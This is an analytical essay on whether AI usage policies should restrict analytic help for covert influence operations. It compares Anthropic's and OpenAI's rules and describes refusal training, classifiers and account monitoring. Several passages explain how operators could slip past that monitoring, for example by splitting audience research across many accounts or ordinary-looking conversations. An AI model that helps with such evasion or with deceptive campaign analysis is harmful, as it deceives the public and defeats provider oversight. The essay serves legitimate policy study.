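# Should AI usage policies restrict analysis and planning for influence operations, and not only content?

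## Influence operations and the help AI can give them

An influence operation is an effort to shape public opinion or political decisions by deception, usually by hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and private firms with paying clients run such operations. Some operators now use general-purpose AI models like ChatGPT and Claude for part of the work. The companies that run those models, known as providers, can see what their customers ask for and block it. They also publish usage policies, which are rules on what people may use the models for.

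Suppose an operator wants to turn a region's voters against a planned water treaty. The operator could ask a model to write fifty comments in the voices of fifty invented locals, which is propaganda that providers already forbid. Or the operator could write the comments by hand and ask the model which voters they would persuade. Polling firms sell this sort of analysis to ordinary clients, and the operator can ask for it without mentioning the invented locals, so it is harder to settle whether providers' policies should restrict it as well.

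*Content help* is a model's help in writing, translating or illustrating what an operation publishes. *Analytic help* is its help in deciding whom to reach, through whom, when and with what plan.

### What counts as an influence operation

Researchers and AI providers define influence operations in nearly the same way. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines them as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience, regardless of who sends the message or whether it is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) similarly describes them as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes while hiding the actors' identity or intentions. By these definitions, a ministry that posts under a false identity is running an influence operation even if everything it posts is accurate,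 but a candidate who lies under his own name is not, however much harm he does. The definition in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is a little wider because it includes an intent to "distort" and treats concealment as typical but not essential.

An influence operation differs from open campaigning, advertising and public diplomacy because it hides its sponsor. A candidate's team may study voters closely and try hard to sway them, but voters know which candidate it works for. An advertiser pays to reach people and puts its brand on the message. In public diplomacy, a government addresses foreigners in its own name, through an embassy or a state broadcaster.

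Some cases are harder to classify as open or deceptive. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) describes one in which Chinese state-controlled media bought Twitter ads to promote content critical of the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. In August 2019 Twitter stopped selling ads to state-controlled media but let them keep their ordinary accounts, so they could still speak openly but could no longer pay to reach people who did not follow them. The paper also mentions two deceptive operations, Baltnews and IUVM, which were networks of seemingly independent outlets controlled by the Kremlin and Iran, respectively.

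Commercial firms make the boundary harder for a provider to see. Goldstein and colleagues noted that political actors were turning to influence-for-hire companies, some of which look like ordinary marketing or public relations firms. They expected such firms to get access to AI models because of their legitimate work. This has since happened in two of the nine operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, where a working advertising or marketing firm ran the deception alongside its normal business.

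### The stages of an operation

An operation of any size involves roughly six kinds of work, and a model can help with all of them.

| Stage | What the operators do | Help a model could give |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Choose the outcome they want and a way to recognise it | Analytic |
| Audience study | Learn who might listen, what divides them and whom they trust | Analytic |
| Accounts and outlets | Set up personas, pages and websites | Mostly technical, with some content (biographies, pictures) |
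| Content | Write, translate and illustrate | Content |
| Distribution | Put the material in front of people | Analytic for the choice of channel and timing, technical for the posting |
| Assessment | Compare results with aims and adjust | Analytic |

Some of the help AI gives influence operations is neither content nor analysis. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a case in which operators used ChatGPT to format data for worksheets, polish their internal work reports and write code to automate logins.

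Investigators describe this work using several frameworks, which differ in how far they cover analysis. The simplest is François's "ABC", which separates manipulative *actors*, deceptive *behaviour* and harmful *content*. François observed that American public debate had focused on actors, such as Russian trolls, while technology companies had focused on behaviour and governments on content. Content draws attention because every user can see it, whereas few outsiders can trace an account to its owner or spot a pattern across hundreds of accounts. François thought regulators exaggerated its role. Facebook had already moved away from content in its policy on *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, meaning groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who they are. When it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting on their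 behaviour, not on what they had posted.

The ABC has no separate category for studying audiences, which happens before the fake accounts do anything a platform could notice. The later *ABCDE Framework* comes closer to covering it by adding D for degree (which audiences the operation targeted and reached) and E for effect.

Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, cut an operation more finely, drawing on the cases that the threat intelligence teams at Meta, Facebook's parent company, regularly handle. Their "online operations kill chain" has ten links, and defenders who break any one of them disrupt at least part of the operation:

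1. acquiring assets, which can be anything from an email address to an office
2. disguising those assets
3. gathering information
4. coordinating and planning
5. testing a platform's defences
6. evading detection
7. indiscriminate engagement
8. targeted engagement
9. compromising other people's accounts or information
10. enabling longevity, which means surviving takedowns

The third and fourth links in Nimmo and Hutchins's chain cover analysis, and no link is specifically for writing. Their examples of the fourth link, planning, are mainly signs of coordination, such as shared spreadsheets and private chat groups. They deliberately left out strategic goals because investigators can only guess at them.

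Nimmo and Hutchins's examples also show that influence operations did analytic work before AI. According to the US Department of Justice, the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that targeted American voters in 2016, tracked the size of American social media groups, how often they posted and how many comments each post drew. Other operations skipped this research. Secondary Infektion, also Russian, once posted a blog about European politics on a forum for Pakistan's civil service. Nimmo and Hutchins call this "post and pray" and classify it as indiscriminate engagement.

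AI providers and social media companies see different parts of an influence operation. An operator who asks a model for a campaign plan has to reveal at least some of the goal to the provider. Anthropic reports that it may see an operation on Claude while people are still building it, before any platform has a post to examine, but that it loses sight of the operation after launch.

DISARM, the most detailed of the frameworks, is an open catalogue of what manipulators do and how defenders respond. According to DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Framework*, work on it started in 2017, it launched in 2019 under the name AMITT, and the European Union, the United Nations and NATO have all used it. The catalogue divides an operation into four phases (plan, prepare, execute, assess), and DISARM Foundation's *DISARM Tactics* lists sixteen tactics under them. Six are analytic: setting a strategy, setting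 objectives, analysing the target audience, microtargeting, choosing channels and assessing effectiveness. Only two, developing narratives and developing content, are mostly writing. The other eight concern accounts, credibility, release, harassment and persistence. This sorting is rough, since choosing a narrative is partly a planning decision, and the counts don't measure how much each tactic matters.

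### Four analytic tasks

Most of the analysis an operator might want from a model falls into four tasks. All four are *dual-use*, meaning they serve legitimate and harmful ends equally well.

*Audience targeting* is dividing people into groups, sometimes as small as one person, and choosing which message each group should get. For example, a health department may find that some parents skip a child's vaccination because the clinic closes at five and others because they fear side effects. It then sends the first group the clinic's Saturday hours and the second a letter from a paediatrician. DISARM Foundation's *Tactic TA13* lists the same activity as "Segment Audiences", a term also familiar in marketing.

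*Influencer ranking* is ordering accounts or people by how well they could carry a message to an audience. A running-shoe company does this to decide which amateur runners get a free pair. The runner with the most followers may rank low if few of those followers run.

*Network mapping* is working out who is connected to whom, and which people link groups that otherwise have little contact. A charity planning a blood-pressure campaign might use it to learn that two barbers and a choir leader together know nearly every older man in a district.

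*Campaign planning* means setting aims, themes, channels, timing, staffing and measures of success. A city that wants more people vaccinated against flu, for example, needs a target number, a start date, a budget for posters and someone to count the vaccinations each week.

A deceptive operator could send a model any of these requests, changing only the nouns. The request for fifty comments in fifty voices is different because the deception is in the request itself. A request to rank local influencers on a water treaty might come from a campaign group, a newspaper, a graduate student or a foreign intelligence service, and the useful answer would be much the same for each.

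### Uplift, effect and reach

*Uplift* is how much more an actor achieves with a model than with the next best means. Anthropic uses the word for how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. The comparison matters because a government that already employs pollsters may gain little from a model's audience study, while a two-person firm might gain a lot. The next best means may also be another model, including an *open-weight* one, which anyone can download and run without the provider seeing its use.

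The uplift a model gives an influence operation is easily confused with the operation's effect. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess digital influence is to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the intervention. That comparison measures the effect of the whole operation. Measuring the model's uplift also requires comparing the operation with the same operation run without the model. If an operation moved 1,000 votes with a model's help and would have moved 900 with a hired analyst instead, its effect is 1,000 votes and the model's uplift is 100.

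Researchers can seldom make such calculations for real cases. Goldstein and colleagues describe one case where the effect, at least, is fairly clear. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency used Facebook to organise a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and neither would have taken place without the agency. Usually researchers have only clicks and shares, which are poor evidence that anyone changed their mind.

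Investigators therefore tend to measure reach. The standard tool is the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), designed so that researchers could compare operations using data available from the moment of posting. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
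3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it outside social media.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

Most of the AI-assisted operations that providers have rated are low on this scale. None of the five operations in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) rose above Category Two. OpenAI put the Russian campaign it exposed in August 2026, which promoted a dubious "expert community", at the lower end of Category Three. Anthropic gave a Category Four rating to a Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic, where an FM radio station broadcast its material daily.

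Low scores are less reassuring than they seem when the concern is targeting. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality but fits badly when an operation doesn't need wide exposure. Anthropic had asked in April 2025 for new measures to cover operations that build relationships and settle into communities. Good targeting reduces the number of people an operation needs to reach. If an operation befriended thirty legislative aides by private message and won over half of them, it would probably be placed in Category One or Two until somebody traced a policy decision back to it.

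### Where a provider can act

A provider has three layers of defence, and arguments about what a model "should refuse" often run them together.

A provider's written policy sets out what customers may not do and gives the provider grounds for closing an account. On its own, it stops only people who read the rules and obey them.

The second layer is trained refusal, in which developers train the model to recognise and decline certain requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists recognising attempts to plan harmful activities among the skills this training should produce. Models have refused analytic help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person with links to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

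Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 94%, in simulated conversations that copied an influence operator's step-by-step tactics. Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run a whole campaign without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still have needed substantial human direction. These results are from April 2026, and newer models have come out since.

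The third layer is monitoring, backed by account bans. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models that screen conversations for particular kinds of violation as they happen and can trigger extra instructions to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. It also summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account. This second method matters more for analytic help, because some misuse looks wrong only in aggregate, and Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example. A single question about which local pages get the most comments is unremarkable, but it looks suspicious if the same account has asked three hundred like it and also requested invented biographies.

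A provider's written policy, model behavior and monitoring can set different limits. The policy could forbid audience analysis for deceptive campaigns, while the model answers ordinary questions about audiences and monitoring is used to find accounts whose requests together amount to an operation. With an open-weight model, the provider can't monitor use this way because there is no account to watch or close. For open political campaigning, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also distinguishes between tasks, permitting campaigns to use OpenAI's tools for internal briefings and planning but prohibiting campaign messaging at scale.

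### The 2023 forecast

Early work on AI and influence operations was mostly about text. The fullest forecast was a 2023 report by Goldstein and colleagues. It came from a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which included a workshop of thirty experts in October 2021. The report listed seven likely changes under François's three headings. More propagandists would enter the field as costs fell, and firms for hire would matter more. Campaigns would grow in scale, existing tactics would get cheaper, and new ones such as one-to-one chatbots would appear. Messages would become more persuasive and harder for investigators to detect, because a model can write a fresh version each time where human operators had copied and pasted.

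Nearly all of this follows from cheaper and better writing. Goldstein and colleagues came closest to describing analytic help when they remarked that operators could test messages on one platform before spreading them to others, and could do so at greater scale. They also foresaw articles tailored to a reader's demographic group, but there the model would be used to write the versions. Among remedies, they listed stricter usage restrictions by providers as a way to cut propagandists off from models that produce realistic text.

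The emphasis on generated text made sense at the time. Goldstein and colleagues had chosen to study it, and the models they knew became incoherent over long passages and could produce at most about 1,500 words. They did say that using a language model was a bit like dealing with a remote employee through a text window, and an employee can do more than write. By May 2024 OpenAI had found that all five operations it had disrupted used its models to generate text, and that some also used them to research public social media activity. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that operators had used Claude to produce target databases, dossiers on opponents and scoring rubrics for their own staff, work that "would otherwise need a staffed program office".

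## What AI companies' rules say today

The written rules of Anthropic and OpenAI cover more than content. Both companies forbid deceptive campaigns, whichever part of the work a customer gives the model. OpenAI also forbids anyone, including honest campaigns, from using its models to decide which voters should get which campaign message. Anthropic had a similar ban for about fourteen months and dropped it in November 2026.

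The rules are vaguer about other analytic help. Neither company mentions influencer ranking or network mapping by name, and campaign planning appears only in OpenAI's list of things it allows. Readers have to infer whether a model may do these tasks from broader rules on deception, profiling and surveillance, and some of those rules seem to have been written with police forces in mind.

### Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2025

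Anthropic's restrictions covered more than text from the start. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) barred everyone from using the company's products "in connection with, including to generate" coordinated inauthentic behaviour, disinformation campaigns and other listed activities. The rule therefore prohibited asking Claude to plan a campaign's posting schedule as well as asking it to write the posts.

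Anthropic also barred businesses from creating targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums, and from using Claude for any political advocacy or lobbying, even if the campaign was honest. A consultancy that sorted voters for a mayoral candidate, in the candidate's own name, would have broken this rule. A volunteer could have done the same job on a personal account, as long as she didn't track anyone's behaviour without consent, which Anthropic forbade for everyone.

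Businesses also could not gather information on a person or group in order to "track, target or report on their identity". This seems to ban some network mapping, but Anthropic's examples were facial recognition, covert tracking, battlefield management and predictive policing, so it probably had security agencies in mind more than campaign consultants.

Anthropic revised its usage policy twice in June 2024, according to the version history in Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) describes the rules before September 2025 as broad prohibitions on all types of lobbying and campaign content. The company had thought this appropriate because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect democratic processes. Its stated worry was about content, although a ban on campaigning also restricts a campaign's analysts.

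Users told Anthropic that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. From 15 September 2025 the company allowed Claude to be used for political work in general. It kept its bans on deception and on disrupting democratic processes, and specifically continued to prohibit voter and campaign targeting. Anthropic said it wanted to stop activity that was "misleading or invasive". Targeting must have been banned mainly for being invasive, since a campaign can target voters without misleading them.

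The clause prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", as Rijo quotes it. If a city council candidate had given Claude a canvassing list with notes on each household and asked who should get her leaflet about parking and who should get the one about schools, that would have broken the rules, even with her name on both leaflets. She could still have asked whether renters or homeowners in a published survey cared more about parking, because the survey contained no individual profiles. She could also have asked Claude to rank the town's Facebook groups or draw up a timetable. The clause covered part of audience targeting and none of the other three tasks.

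### What changed in November 2026

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026 without the targeting clause. Rijo and Cornelißen (2026) both noticed the removal, Cornelißen in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for teams that build products on Claude. The title of the elections section used to end with a reference to "Targeted Campaign Activities" and now ends after "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes".

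The election rules that remain in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* concern deception and disruption. Customers may not pose as a candidate or an election authority, spread false information about politics, interfere with voting, or use deception or intimidation to keep people from voting. They also may not send voters automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin. Under these rules alone, Claude may now sort the council candidate's canvassing list.

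Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents this as "refocusing" the elections section and says the company has refined its restrictions on political content in every version. It also describes most of the new policy as clarification of existing rules. Dropping the ban on sorting voters by profile is more than a clarification, because a campaign that did this violated the policy on 11 November but would have been within the elections rules the next day.

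In the same revision, Anthropic wrote a new section against deceptive campaigns. It had caught state-run media, official propaganda bodies and private companies using Claude to operate fake accounts and invented news sites. According to Anthropic, its policy already prohibited all this, but in pieces spread over the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The new section applies to political and commercial deception alike and lists six kinds of conduct:

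- running fake personas, accounts, outlets or organisations to mislead people about who is speaking or how many agree
- concealing who sponsors a message meant to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers
- spreading material through outlets that look independent but have a common source
- planting material of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it
- building, improving or contributing to tools, systems or infrastructure for deceptive campaigns
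- marketing, selling or raising money for any of these

The last two items matter most for analytic help. A firm that uses Claude to build a database of targets for a network of fake accounts is contributing to infrastructure for deception, even if Claude never writes a post. Using Claude to write a sales pitch for such a service also breaks the rule, perhaps before the service exists. The rule does not affect honest marketing agencies, because Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such. If an agency runs a deceptive campaign alongside its ordinary business, only the deceptive work is prohibited.

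None of the six items mentions studying an audience or drawing up a plan. An operator might write fifty fake comments by hand and ask the model only which voters they would persuade. The model's advice is hardly a tool, a system or infrastructure. To act against this operator, Anthropic would have to rely on the section's title, which forbids customers to "engage in deceptive campaigns", and on the fact that the six items are introduced as examples. That seems enough, because someone who does the research for a deceptive campaign is engaging in it, on any ordinary reading.

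Anthropic could still have been clearer about planning. Its rules forbid customers to make or "plan the deployment" of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but they have no matching phrase for influence operations. A similar phrase would have made clear to customers, and to the people who train the model, that a plan for a deceptive campaign counts as part of the campaign.

### Profiling and surveillance

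Anthropic's policy no longer includes the targeting clause, so its rules on personal data now affect honest analysis most directly. Some of these rules are stricter than a campaign manager might expect, and others are looser.

Anthropic's rule on profiles is loose because it applies only when the profiles further another use that the policy prohibits. In those cases, customers may not combine personal data from several sources into profiles of individuals to sell or disclose to third parties without those individuals' awareness and agreement. A data broker that profiles voters for an honest campaign doesn't seem to break the rule. Doing the same for a troll farm would break it, but would probably also break the rules on deceptive campaigns.

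The rule on tracking has no such condition. Nobody may use Claude to "target or track" a person without consent by monitoring that person's location, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban also covers "analysis of previously collected data". Cornelißen reads this as treating a company that searches old logs or chat histories to follow particular people the same as one that watches them live.

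This could cover a good deal of network mapping, because a map of who knows whom records people's associations. The charity from the previous section, which wants to find the barbers and choir leaders who know a district's older men, would comply if its volunteers asked those men whom they talk to and the men agreed to the use of their answers. But if it collected everybody's friend lists from social media and asked Claude to find the people who link the groups, it may be tracking associations without consent, however good its purpose. Anthropic exempts aggregated or anonymised analysis, but that is little use to the charity, which needs to know whom to contact.

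It is uncertain whether Anthropic would apply the rule this way. Its examples are facial recognition, battlefield management, predictive policing and monitoring in criminal investigations. Mapping a network once is not obviously "monitoring" anyone. The council candidate's canvassing list probably falls outside the rule, since knocking on doors and writing down the answers isn't monitoring in any normal sense. The rule might well cover a file her staff built by following what named voters post online.

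Ranking influencers may violate a different provision. Anthropic bars customers from scoring individuals on their "trustworthiness or social behavior" unless those people know or consent. Taken literally, this covers a shoe company that ranks runners by how many of their followers run. The provision seems to respond to fears of government social credit systems, and it would be odd to use it against a shoe company. Anthropic could still cite it against an operator who ranks private citizens by how much their neighbours trust them.

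Political targeting is also absent from Anthropic's list of high-risk uses, which the company permits with conditions. An employer who uses Claude to rank job applicants must have a qualified person review the ranking and must tell the applicants that AI was involved. Similar duties apply to credit, housing, insurance, education and several other areas. A campaign that uses Claude to rank voters does not have to have the ranking reviewed or tell the voters about it. Anthropic has in effect moved voter targeting from prohibited to unregulated, rather than permitting it with conditions.

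### OpenAI's ban on political campaigning

In February 2021, OpenAI clarified that customers could not build generators of tweets and Instagram posts, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). The version in force since 20 November 2026 is much broader and prohibits any use for political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or "demobilization" (discouraging people from taking part). OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists that month's changes, which are mainly to rules on training rival models, on minors, on high-stakes uses and on national security, and does not mention political campaigning among them.

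OpenAI bans political campaigning but defines it narrowly. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, limits the term to generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Campaigns may use ChatGPT for planning documents, staff memos and event logistics. They may also use it to summarise polls, analyse data, look for trends, and brainstorm slogans or themes that a person will deliver.

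But they may not use it for "assessing which individual voter, donor, supporter, or audience should receive which campaign message". The word "audience" makes this broader than Anthropic's old clause, which concerned individual profiles. The council candidate may ask ChatGPT to summarize a survey and learn that renters are angry about parking, but she may not then ask whether renters should get the parking leaflet. Anyone who has read the summary can guess the answer, so the rule has very little effect on a simple campaign. It has more effect on a campaign with two hundred thousand voters on file and thirty versions of a leaflet, because no staff member could do the matching in her head.

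The rule also fits poorly with the text around it. OpenAI tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates messages at scale or automates their distribution. A campaign that used ChatGPT only to match voters with leaflets, and wrote and delivered the leaflets itself, could truthfully answer no. Yet OpenAI includes this matching in a list of prohibited uses that it introduces as examples of things campaigns may not create or distribute automatically. OpenAI most likely set out to restrict mass messaging and added targeting because it usually comes just before. The company evidently intends the ban, since it says flatly elsewhere on the page that no one may use its services to determine which individuals should receive particular messages.

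OpenAI says it set these limits to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Limits with that purpose should presumably end at some point, but OpenAI gives no date or condition for ending them. Anthropic's reason in 2025 was different, since voter targeting does not become less invasive as people get used to it.

The definition of campaigning leaves out some similar political activity. If the planned water treaty goes to a referendum, a group that opposes it is campaigning on a ballot measure and may not ask ChatGPT which message to send to which voters. If the national parliament decides instead, the same group is not campaigning under OpenAI's definition. It may be lobbying, which OpenAI also prohibits, but the help page explains only campaigning in detail.

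OpenAI has no separate section on influence operations like Anthropic's, but its general rules bar customers from using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities, including through impersonation. The help page adds fake testimonials, fake voter letters, fake comments and other *astroturfing*, which means making a sponsored campaign look like a spontaneous local one. Since the general rule covers any use, a request for analysis that serves such a campaign breaks it too. The mention of vulnerabilities may be especially relevant to targeting. For example, an operator who asks which recently widowed pensioners would be easiest to frighten is plainly seeking analysis to exploit them.

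OpenAI's written rules on profiling are stricter than Anthropic's. Customers may never use its services to evaluate or classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and OpenAI's examples include profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. Read literally, this would stop the shoe company from identifying keen amateur runners, and most of the marketing industry from doing similar work. OpenAI probably doesn't intend that, but it repeats the restriction at the foot of its campaigning page, which suggests that it expects campaigns in particular to take notice.

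### The four tasks compared

The table shows how both policies apply to the analytic tasks. Some cells involve judgement, because most of these tasks fall under rules that don't name them.

| Task | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience targeting | Banned only if deceptive, unless it relies on tracking people without consent | Banned for candidates, parties and ballot measures, honest or not; elsewhere banned if it deceives people or profiles individuals |
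| Influencer ranking | Silent on the task; banned if deceptive, and possibly if it scores private individuals without their knowledge | Silent on the task; banned if deceptive, and on a literal reading if it classifies individuals by their behaviour |
| Network mapping | Silent on the task; banned if deceptive or if it tracks people's associations without consent; aggregated analysis allowed | Silent on the task; banned if deceptive or if it profiles people from private information without authorisation |
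| Campaign planning | Silent on the task; banned only if deceptive | Allowed for internal use; banned if deceptive |

Both companies give a deceptive operator the same answer in every row. They differ most clearly on honest campaigns. In the first row, OpenAI refuses the council candidate something that Anthropic now permits.

OpenAI's ban is still of some use against operators because the company doesn't have to prove deception to enforce it. If an account asks which of ten thousand named voters should get which message about a candidate, OpenAI can act on the request alone, whoever is behind it. Anthropic could do the same until November, but now it needs some sign of a hidden sponsor, fake accounts or another violation.

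Local law can restore some of the restrictions Anthropic removed. Anthropic forbids any use that breaks the law where the customer is, so a campaign that ignores its country's legal limits on political targeting may still violate the policy.

### Who is asking

Both companies also restrict some customers whatever they ask for, which helps when a request looks innocent on its own.

OpenAI prohibits use for national security, intelligence or law enforcement purposes without its review and approval. An intelligence officer who asks ChatGPT to describe the readership of three foreign newspapers for unapproved official work therefore breaks the rules, though a journalism student could ask the same thing without approval. Services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models also need approval, which makes it harder for an operator to conceal its use by going through a reseller that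 follows the law. Anthropic has a separate policy on supported regions and, according to Cornelißen, has clarified which companies it excludes because of their location or ownership.

The same provisions let each company make exceptions for governments it trusts. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt its restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authority, if it judges that the contract and accompanying safeguards are adequate to limit the harm. OpenAI grants case-by-case exceptions that apply only to the approved partner, use and conditions, and it may require written terms.

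These exceptions matter because governments run many influence operations, and a government that is not hostile to the United States might get permission to use AI for one. In an earlier statement on exceptions, Anthropic gave foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it might allow, but said the ban on disinformation campaigns would still apply in such a case. Its current policy does not list any rules that apply under every contract. OpenAI does name limits for all its national security customers, covering human judgement in high-stakes decisions, mass domestic surveillance, and evasion of legal obligations and oversight, but none of them covers covert persuasion of foreign publics.

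None of this is evidence that either company has approved an influence operation, but analysis would be the easiest part of one to approve. A defence ministry asking which groups in a neighbouring country distrust their government, and whom those groups listen to, could accurately describe the work as intelligence analysis. The provider might never learn what the ministry did with the answer.

### How sure a provider must be

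Anthropic has also lowered the level of proof it needs to act. In 2023 it reserved the right to step in if it "discovered" a violation. In the 2025 version it could restrict or close an account if it "learned" of one. Since November 2026 it has only needed to "suspect that you may have violated" the policy. Rijo, who compares the last two versions, notes that Anthropic added milder responses at the same time, so it can now warn customers or limit their access before suspending them.

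This change may do more to restrict analytic help than anything in the section on deceptive campaigns. A provider that had to wait for proof would rarely act on a request to rank local pages on a water treaty. It also burdens honest customers whose work resembles an operator's, such as a researcher who studies troll farms by reconstructing their target lists. OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a rule wrongly. Anthropic names programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences through which customers with legitimate reasons can apply for adjusted safeguards, but names none for people who study propaganda.

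Operators can try to avoid suspicion by spreading their questions over several accounts. Anthropic's rules on platform abuse separately ban coordinating malicious activity across accounts to avoid detection. As with the rest of its policy, Anthropic can enforce this ban only after it notices a violation. OpenAI used to check customers earlier and require developers to register their applications. It stopped doing so in November 2022 and has since relied on a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

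Violations of the election rules seem to be rare, at least those that a provider can see in a single conversation. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app were about elections or voting. Requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002%, or one conversation in 50,000. The ban on voter targeting was still in force when Anthropic published the figure in October 2026, so there is little sign that many people were running into the ban by asking Claude to sort voters. The count is less informative about professional operators, because an operation needs only a few accounts and might not have added anything to the total if it spread its audience research over forty ordinary-looking conversations.

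## The case for restricting analytic tasks

A provider that bans only deceptive campaigns must detect deception before it can act. A stricter rule would restrict the analysis itself, barring a model from sorting voters, ranking local influencers, mapping political networks or drawing up campaign plans for anyone trying to sway an election, a referendum or a government decision. The provider would only have to recognise the task and its political setting. The rule would block an influence operator asking which voters to target over a water treaty, but it would also block a council candidate who wants help with her canvassing list.

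The case for accepting that cost rests on five premises:

1. Text is now cheap, so judgement about whom to reach is the scarcer input.
2. A model can replace analysts whom only well-funded operators could hire.
3. The provider sees the planning before the operator publishes anything.
4. A profile harms the person it describes even if nobody sends that person a message.
5. Safeguards in cybersecurity and biology already cover preparation as well as the finished product.

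### Who supports it

No published proposal seems to restrict all four tasks by name. Harper (2024) came closest in *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. He asked AI companies to ban political campaigning and demographic targeting "at least in the short term". The ban would apply to every user and would include collecting, processing or inferring data about elections and voting. It would cover audience targeting and much else, such as a political scientist's request that a model compare turnout in two counties. Harper did not mention influencer ranking or network mapping.

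Harper argued, in part, that developers should be wary until more was known, because researchers had only begun to learn how campaigns used these tools. That argument weakens as evidence comes in. A year later, Linzer and Harper (2025) wrote in *Countdown to the Midterms* that generative AI had not caused the catastrophe some people feared in 2024, though they warned against mistaking this for stability.

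OpenAI partly holds this position today, since it bans matching voters with campaign messages but allows campaign planning. Others share the worry but propose different remedies. In October 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, said that AI tools can help foreign actors plan operations and "identify audiences to target" (Drozdiak, 2026, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, Bloomberg). But his requests to AI companies in March 2026 dealt with manipulated media and impersonation (Warner, 2026). Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), a letter from civil society groups, asked developers to restrict election-related uses, for example by having chatbots send people who ask how to vote to an official website. *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* (Chiacchiaro, 2025) accepted that microtargeting does harm,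 but proposed civic education and would not hold providers responsible for users' misuse.

### Cheap text and scarce judgement

Two publications support the claim that AI makes text for influence operations easy to produce. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism more than half the time. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that even small models could keep a persona's style consistent, and concluded that fully automated production of influence content was within reach.

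When AI makes propaganda easy to write, the tasks that are still hard start to limit an influence operation. In September 2024, a US intelligence official quoted in The Washington Times (2024) named three things foreign actors would need to master: getting past AI tools' restrictions undetected, building sophisticated models of their own, and targeting and spreading their material strategically. The official thought they were behind in all three. Two years later, Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, told Bloomberg that AI agents would handle everything from reconnaissance to distribution. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that infiltrate communities and fabricate consensus. Both are easier for an operator who knows whom a community listens to. If these assessments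 are right, a provider that refuses only to write propaganda withholds the help that operators can most easily get elsewhere.

The main objection is that knowing whom to target doesn't make those people easier to persuade. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* argues that mass persuasion is inherently hard, that target audiences are difficult to reach, and that AI-driven microtargeting has had limited effect in political campaigns. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also leaves open whether AI-assisted campaigns influence public opinion, even though AI can increase the quantity and quality of those campaigns.

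One reply is that many operations don't need to persuade anyone. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Such an operation needs people who will pass a story on, and ranking influencers is one way to find them. The Knight Institute's point that reaching audiences is difficult also supports restriction, because operators gain more from help with difficult tasks.

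A harder problem is that the argument based on how easily AI produces text can also be used against restricting analysis. Many models can write text, including open-weight models that no provider monitors, and many of the same models can sort a list of voters. Supporters of restriction would have to show that analysis depends more than writing does on having the best model. That is plausible, because a campaign can still use a clumsy comment, but a bad target list sends all its messages to the wrong people. This difference has yet to be measured, so it remains a guess.

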